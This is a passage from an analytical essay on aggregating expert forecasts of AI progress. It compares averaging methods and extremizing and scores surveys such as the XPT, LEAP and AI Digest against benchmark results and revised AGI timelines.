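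The methods differ most when one member is very confident. Suppose the member at 60% learns of an unpublished result and moves to 99%. The median stays at 20%, while the mean rises to 35% and the average of log-odds to 39%. If she is right, the median leaves out the panel's best information. But suppose she stays at 60% and the member at 5% carelessly enters 0.1%. The mean barely changes, but the average of log-odds falls from 21% to 11%. A forecast of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero, whatever the others forecast. An organiser who averages log-odds therefore has to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

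Matching the average to the scoring rule also guarantees that the combined forecast scores better than its members do on average, unless they all agree. The mean of their probabilities has this guarantee for the Brier score, and the average of their log-odds has it for the logarithmic penalty. In this example, averaging the log-odds gives a penalty 0.12 lower than the members' average, whether or not the event happens.

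### When to extremize

Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose three forecasters all start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of news with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each then says 75%, so every ordinary average is also 75%. But someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds by 27 and say 96%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 3 gives the same answer.

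If all three members had read the same piece of news, 75% would already be correct, and extremizing would count that news three times. The right factor in this example is therefore between 1 and 3, depending on how much of their evidence the members share.

Moving the aggregate away from 50% can be wrong even when the members have different evidence. Suppose the three members start from a base rate of 10% instead. Each sees one of the same three pieces of news and moves to 25%, while someone who had seen all three would say 75%. Extremizing with a factor of 1.5 lowers the aggregate to 16%, because 25% is below 50%. The organiser should instead ask the members for their base rates, measure how far the average log-odds have moved from that starting point, and multiply that distance by the factor.

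Extremizing also magnifies shared errors. If a panel relies on an outdated trend and its aggregate is 30% when 60% would be right, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 22% and worsens the expected Brier score by 0.11.

Wang and colleagues compared the plain mean with the average of log-odds multiplied by 2, a factor that earlier researchers had recommended. How well each method did depended heavily on the panel. The scores below are averages over the datasets from each source.

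| Source | Share of questions the majority got right | Brier score of the mean | Brier score after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | 90–96% | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 86–92% | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| MIT studies (7) | 58–76% | 0.410 | 0.526 |

The extremized forecast beat the mean in all seven tournament datasets and lost to it in all seven MIT datasets, where it did worse on average than answering 50% to every question. The extremized forecast also averages log-odds instead of probabilities, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the theory that moving the forecast further in the crowd's direction helps when most people are on the right side of 50% and hurts when many are on the wrong side.

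An organiser can't easily know in advance which kind of panel an AI panel will resemble. A chip specialist and a policy specialist have different evidence, which favours extremizing, but they may share a mistaken view of the pace of progress. The organiser could choose the extremizing factor that would have worked best on the panel's resolved questions, but if those questions all depended on one year's progress, they provide little more than a single test. Without a better record, the safest choice is a factor of 1, which leaves the aggregate unchanged.

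Another method, minimal pivoting, is meant to correct for shared information without assuming that 50% is the starting point. Each member gives a forecast and predicts the average of the others' forecasts. The aggregate is twice the mean forecast minus the mean of those predictions. If members forecast 40% on average but expect the others to average 30%, the aggregate is 50%.

In the earlier example, the panel members all know a published estimate of 2050 for AGI. If their private evidence averages 2030, and they forecast 2040 on average and expect the others to say 2045, minimal pivoting gives 2035. This is closer than the plain mean to what their private evidence supports. However, the method beat the plain mean in only four of the seven MIT datasets, and its average Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.42 against 0.41.

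### Combining AI timelines

For AI timelines, the organiser can average either dates or probabilities, and the results can differ by many years. Suppose two forecasters give these percentiles for the arrival of AGI:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Second | 2035 | 2060 | 2100 |

The average of the two experts' medians is 2045. The first expert gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2035 and the second gives 10%, so their average probability of AGI by 2035 is 50%. If the organiser averages probabilities instead of medians, the panel's median is 2035, ten years earlier. The panel's chance of AGI by 2045 is then about 60%, rather than the 50% implied by a median of 2045.

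Averaging probabilities also preserves more of the disagreement than averaging percentiles does. The average of the two 90th percentiles is between 2067 and 2068, but if the second forecaster's probability rises evenly between 2060 and 2100, the average probability does not reach 90% until about 2090.

Averaging dates is reasonable if two forecasters are making noisy estimates from the same model of progress, because their errors may cancel. If they hold rival theories, one of which is probably close to the truth, the average date can fall in a period that neither forecaster considers likely. Someone estimating the chance of AGI before 2035 should average the forecasters' probabilities instead. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how Metaculus does the same for numerical questions by averaging forecasters' whole probability distributions.

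Extremizing the probability for each year would leave the median date unchanged but narrow the range around it. With a factor of 1.5, a 10% chance becomes 4% and a 90% chance becomes 96%. This would make the panel look much more certain of the date, even if its members had all relied on the same trend.

Averaging probabilities also works when some forecasters think the event may never happen. Suppose a third forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by 2035 and only a 40% chance of ever arriving, so she has no median date. If the organiser leaves her out, the panel looks too optimistic about early arrival. If he enters 2100 for her, the average of the three medians is 2063, but if he enters 3000, it is 2363. Averaging the probabilities requires no invented date, and the panel's chance of AGI by 2035 is (90 + 10 + 5) ÷ 3 = 35%.

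The organiser should also report the panel's average probability of "never" separately. If the three forecasters give it 0%, 5% and 60%, the average is about 22%. If the average exceeds 50%, the panel has no median date, and the organiser should say so rather than publish a year.

Some surveys ask how likely an event is and then when it will happen if it does. The second answer assumes that the event happens, so a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that AGI will ever arrive, and a median of 2055 if it does, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2055. Averaging these conditional dates can also give too much influence to people who doubt that the event will happen. Suppose one panel member gives a 90% chance of AGI, with a median of 2050 if it arrives, and another gives 10%, with a median of 2030. A simple average of the dates is 2040. But the first member contributes nine-tenths of the chance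 of AGI in the panel's combined forecast, so her dates should get nine times the weight of the second member's.

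## Checking forecasts of AI capability against what happened

Organisers can find out whether they chose good weights and averaging methods only after questions resolve. Enough AI questions have now resolved for a first check, but most are about benchmark scores, and they cover only a few years.

### The first results from the XPT

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. Participants made these forecasts in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

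| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results.

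The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Below, we score each group as a single forecaster.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 1.91 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Someone who said 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Both groups came close to the worst possible Brier score of 2. The experts' Brier score was 12% lower (better) than the superforecasters', while their logarithmic penalty was 35% lower. The gap between the logarithmic penalties depends on the ratio of the two forecasts, and the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI would now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%, so the result is useful evidence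 but far from conclusive.

The experts also risked very little by giving the higher number. If no system had reached the gold standard, their Brier score would have been 0.015 and the superforecasters' 0.001. The experts' 8.6% had the better expected score as long as the true probability was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

The superforecasters' weakness on AI does not appear when all subjects are combined. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A possible reason is that the superforecasters did better on climate questions. They and the experts both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from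 experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general expectation that little will change would make forecasts more accurate on questions like these but less accurate on AI benchmarks. If the superforecasters had that expectation, an organiser who picks forecasters by their overall record may be picking the wrong people for AI.

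### Simple rules and the panel median

The institute also compared participants with two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither, but they did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but no evidence that it beat assuming the trend would continue.

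Extending a trend is not necessarily the best way to forecast AI. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits the MATH benchmark. But a trend line takes almost no effort to produce, so an organiser should enter one for every numerical question and check whether the panel's forecasts are more accurate.

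The XPT's short-run results do not show whose forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 to believe, although those are the forecasts many readers care about most. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view on whether AI threatens humanity.

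Noise may explain some of this. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.2. Still, these results don't support the claim that the good forecasters are on one side of the debate.

### The record before 2022

Forecasters had also underestimated AI benchmark scores before the XPT. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt as saying that the true score fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

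Some later forecasts were more accurate. In Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, the best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below what he had expected. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile, slightly above what he had expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus crowd was also well calibrated, and machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead says the experts were furthest off, so how the groups rank is less certain than the direction of the error.

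The direction of error is also less clear in older forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and finds that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% intervals was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten humans. Their forecast that AI would write a high-school history essay by about 2023 was excellent. Experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, were less accurate, because they thought the same milestone was still years away.

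### A survey that was nearly right about benchmarks

A survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, is the best counterexample to the idea that everyone underestimates AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of the 421 respondents, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

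OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open, raised the top scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Where a benchmark has two starting points, the table gives the later one.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
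| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before the recorded score was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. Measured against the corrected score, the forecast missed by more than the SWE-bench forecast did, and in the opposite direction. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. The XPT's individual forecasters did not beat that baseline across their questions.

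The other two forecasts in the table were further off, in opposite directions. The median revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Public concern barely rose, though the median respondent had expected it to grow about four- or fivefold.

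Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

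About a third of respondents also gave valid 80% intervals. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, the share was only 58%. The benchmark average is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because several hundred intervals were checked against only five outcomes. All 146 intervals for SWE-bench, for example, were checked against the same result.

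These people were unusual in expecting fast progress, but that may not be why they did well. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later. The second group was slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). As a possible explanation, Epoch AI suggests that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, if she doubts that benchmarks measure what matters.

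The survey also contains a little evidence about updating. When OpenAI announced o3, the top FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI rightly calls this a slight overreaction, but the revised median was much closer to the result than the old one. Someone at the old median who raised their forecast by only a point or two would still have been too low. Because this comparison uses only medians, it can't show whether individuals who moved less were more or less accurate than the others.

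### What LEAP's early outcomes look like

There has been less time to test the forecasts of LEAP's panellists, but several early results have already exceeded them. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panellists forecast the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

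However, the hard section had only 15 problems, according to a note in the institute's post, so the median forecast for 2026 amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. When the panellists made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With 15 problems, a model that scores 33% might have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the recorded score, but three extra problems are weak evidence of how badly the experts misjudged programming ability.

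The second result concerns a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026, when LEAP's eighth survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

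Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. The record doubled in eighteen days. That jump overstates how fast the technology improved, because METR adds a model's score to its chart all at once, when it finishes measuring the model. The experts and superforecasters may still turn out to be right if no later measurement is much higher. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panellists could have seen the Mythos figure before they answered.

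FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between panels. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected a top score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, a LEAP panellist who forecast 32% by the end of 2026 was, by his own account, more optimistic than most of the panel. The top score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents were mostly people already interested in rapid AI progress when they signed up, while the institute chose LEAP's experts to represent several professions. The self-selected respondents did much better on this question, and an organiser could not have predicted that from the participants' credentials.

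### Todd's comparison

That panellist was Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He found that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He says that someone would have done well by expecting whatever these leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

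Todd's strongest examples concern mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. If the solution holds up, his logarithmic penalty would be 2.66 and his Brier score 1.73. But if mathematicians are still checking it at the deadline, a question with strict rules could resolve "no", and his forecast would then score very well.

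Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that has otherwise predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

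Todd is probably right about the direction of the error, since his finding agrees with the XPT and with LEAP's early outcomes. The size of the error is harder to judge from his comparison, partly because he wrote in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of the year, and scoring questions before their deadline favours optimists. Superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in revenue for the leading companies already counts as a miss, while Todd's own forecast of $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high, remains open until the year ends.

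His choice of topics also makes forecasters look less accurate than they would if he had given each kind of question equal weight. He gives most space to mathematics, programming and company revenue, where progress was fastest. He mentions more briefly that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Most forecasters had also expected 4% of work tasks to be done with help from AI by the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, which was modestly higher and within his own interval.

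He is also grading his own forecasts. His conclusion that AI was not overhyped supports his 2025 article, and he decides which of its informal statements count as forecasts. He does report that three or four of those statements predicted slower progress than occurred, and that two of his five LEAP forecasts missed badly. Five forecasts are far too few to rank him against anyone else.

His account of why he went wrong is more useful than the ranking. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to choose which trend to use. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast halfway between the two. That was reasonable, but because the faster trend continued, it produced errors in the same direction on every question.

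His other mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise by equal amounts. Todd now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A convenient way to apply this idea is to assume that the odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals, which also keeps scores from passing 100%. A score that starts at 2% then rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who sees the first step and adds two points each time will predict only 14% for the sixth. Under the same rule, scores rise more slowly near 100%, which may be why the survey's respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench.

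### Company leaders who missed

AI company leaders have missed many of their deadlines, as we would expect even if they were only slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists among the failed forecasts Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by then. It also lists an older forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

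The only successful forecast is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, made in a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold.

The success rate of one in five is low, but it comes from a weak source. The site names no author, uses two language models to check its verdicts, and is meant to record the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025 is also a matter of opinion.

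The two accounts of company leaders are compatible because they measure different things. If a chief executive says that something will happen within six months and it happens after twelve, he is wrong on a yes-or-no question, and if he was certain, he gets the worst possible Brier score. But his date was six months off, which is closer than that of a researcher who expected it in ten years. An organiser who wants to use such statements should treat them as dates and lengthen the predicted wait, as Todd suggests, rather than enter them as probabilities of 100%.

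### A million forecasts in twelve domains

A much larger study had a different result. Across twelve domains, and over periods from hours to years, events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) quotes this main result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The study, from Tel Aviv University, analysed about a million resolved questions and contracts from Metaculus and three markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. It had circulated as *The knowability of the future* before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in October 2026.

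Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out. If events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time in one domain and 80% of the time in another, and both domains have the same number of questions, the combined record looks perfectly calibrated. The researchers found such errors. Belizovsky (2026), in *Study From Tel Aviv University*, a Hebrew report for the science site Hayadan, says that forecasts were too high for technology, military conflicts and international relations, and too low for elections.

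Technological events therefore happened less often than the crowds expected, which is the opposite of what the XPT and LEAP show for AI. The two findings need not conflict, because technology covers far more than AI, and even questions about AI differ. Companies often launch products later than they announced, so a crowd that believes the announcements will give probabilities that are too high, much as the chief executives do. When a benchmark question sets a threshold that looks distant, a crowd can give probabilities that are too low.

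The study is good evidence that crowds on these platforms are broadly calibrated. It is also a reason not to apply the same correction to all of an AI panel's forecasts. If an organiser raised every probability about AI because the XPT's forecasters had been too cautious about benchmarks, the panel's forecasts of product launches might get worse.

### Why thirty questions can count as two

Even a large number of resolved AI questions may contain little information, because one surprise can affect them all. If the errors on n questions have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then the average error is as uncertain as if there were only

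n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. This is the effective sample size. It comes from the formula that showed why a larger panel of like-minded forecasters brings little benefit, with questions in place of people. For 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 30 / 15.5, or 1.9.

| Questions | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
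| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

Adding questions can't raise the effective number of questions above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two, and three hundred questions are barely better than thirty.

How strongly the XPT's four AI results favour the experts' view depends on how correlated the results are, which nobody has measured. If they were independent, their joint probability was about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. At the other extreme, one common cause might drive all four, so that whenever AI became good enough for the Olympiad, it would also do at least as well on the other three tests as it actually did. The joint probability would then be that of the least likely result, 2.3% by the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6% by the experts',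 and the evidence for the experts' view would fall back to 3.7 to 1.

There is some evidence about how strongly errors in forecasting different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because a single underlying capability raises them all, but this doesn't show that people's errors in forecasting those scores are correlated. In the 2025 survey, two results were well above the median forecast, one was below it, and two were almost exactly on it. If a single surprise had caused all the errors, they should have gone in the same direction, as they did in the XPT. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure may be lower for forecasts that look only a year ahead.

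When an organiser compares two forecasters, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on different questions. A surprise that worsens both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged. But if one forecaster is generally more optimistic about AI than the other, the differences will be highly correlated.

Suppose the true gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores is 0.14, the same as between the best and worst groups of updaters in the Good Judgment Project, and that the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 30 independent questions, the standard error is 0.055, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors and would usually be visible. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 between questions, the standard error is 0.22, and luck could easily hide or reverse the gap. The organiser would need about 18 independent questions to make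 the gap twice the standard error. At 30 questions a year, equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, that would take nine or ten years, assuming each year's surprise is unrelated to the last. It would take two to three years if the organiser could reduce the correlation to 0.1 by asking about chip supply, regulation, prices and public opinion as well as benchmarks.

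## Judging revisions of AI timelines that cannot yet be scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match human intelligence, but forecasters revise them every few months. Readers can still ask why a forecast changed. The forecasters may have seen new evidence about AI, they may have changed their question or their model, or different people may have answered. New evidence and better reasoning give readers reason to revise their own views, but a change in who answered does not.

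### The same people, asked twice

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question for the first time. It asked panellists, as it had nine months earlier, how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is as important as the rise of humans.

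Each panellist divides 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question both times. The experts' mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in the panel or the wording therefore cannot explain the rise.

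These averages hide most of the individual changes. Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five, so the large moves show no clear direction. If the large moves averaged 1.5 levels, they raised the overall mean by only 0.06, and more than two-thirds of the rise came from people who moved by one level or less. Some of the large moves may not be changes of mind, because panellists who have forgotten their earlier answer can easily give a different one.

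The expected level also doesn't show how a forecast changed. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises the expected level by 0.20. Moving 10 points from level 8 to level 10 raises it by the same amount but is a much more dramatic claim. Most of the change seems to have been of the milder kind. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

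The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts but started lower, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters may have been catching up, since those in the XPT had underestimated AI progress by more than its experts had. The experts may also have moved too little. Each person answered only twice, so we can't tell whether anyone moved in small steps. For example, someone who went from 8 to 9 after a model release and back to 8 a month later would appear not to have moved.

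### Forecasts that should fit together

An organiser can also check whether a panel's near and distant forecasts are consistent. In one survey, the median expert forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implied a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so together the two forecasts imply that growth slows to one doubling every 29 to 39 months, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. The median superforecaster's date for a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours was 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

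A slowdown is possible, for example if investment falls sharply, but a forecaster who expects one should be able to explain why. The two medians may also come from different people, so an organiser should run this check on each person's answers.

LEAP's AGI dates need similar care, because they apply only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the median expert expects AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. If the experts later raised the 80% to 90% and kept their other answers the same, the conditional median would still be 2050, but the overall chance would pass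 50% about four years sooner.

### When the respondents or the wording change

The AI Impacts surveys show larger shifts that are harder to interpret. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the results of the fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

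| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. Portfolio describes this as a fall in the wait from 45 years to 18, which is correct but sounds more dramatic, because eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the forecasts.

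The wording of the question affects forecasts more than any of these shifts. Forecasts put the automation of every occupation 56 years later than AI outperforming people at every task, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, and the surveyors do not know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues say that different framings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A constant framing effect cancels out when researchers compare rounds that used the same questions. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions that year were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording explain little of the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

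The respondents changed between rounds. AI Impacts had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2024 round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, received answers from 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. A median can move a long way when the mix of respondents changes. If 45% of a sample say 2035 and 55% say 2055, the median is 2055. If the shares are reversed in the next sample, the median is 2035, even though nobody has changed their mind.

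The change in the mix of respondents may have hidden part of the shift. The surveyors think their sample contains too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than others do, the forecast of the field as a whole may have moved by more than five years since 2023.

Medians can also jump because people favour round numbers. The surveys' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. But when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If one respondent in fifty had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. Median dates can jump in the same way if many people answer 2040 or 2050.

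The group of people forecasting on Metaculus changes continually. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the site's forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI had gone from about 50 years away to about five. Some of that shift could have come from people who joined because they expected AGI soon.

These dates can also move later just because time passes. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every month and the median wait is four years, the median wait will still be four years after a year without AGI, so the median date moves a year later without any bad news. When such a date moves only three months later over a year, the forecasters have become more optimistic about progress, although the dates on a chart would appear to show the opposite.

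### When the model changes

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027* and often revises its forecast dates by a year or more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because he still considered it the most likely single year (the mode).

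That distinction later caused confusion. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others exaggerated the change by comparing its old modes with its new medians. Suppose a forecaster's mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. If her median moves to 2030, a reporter who compares it with the old mode will report a delay of three years instead of one.

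A new model can also change a forecast without any news about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had less to revise because he had already allowed for mistakes in the old model. His median for a similar milestone was 2030, while the old model gave December 2028.

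In 2026 the group added a method that uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months. Two people with the same evidence and the same formula can therefore make forecasts almost two years apart.

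The group also estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it includes and how it averages them. At 75% of that pace, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. However, one measure, the speed-up in AI research, falls short partly because the group has lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

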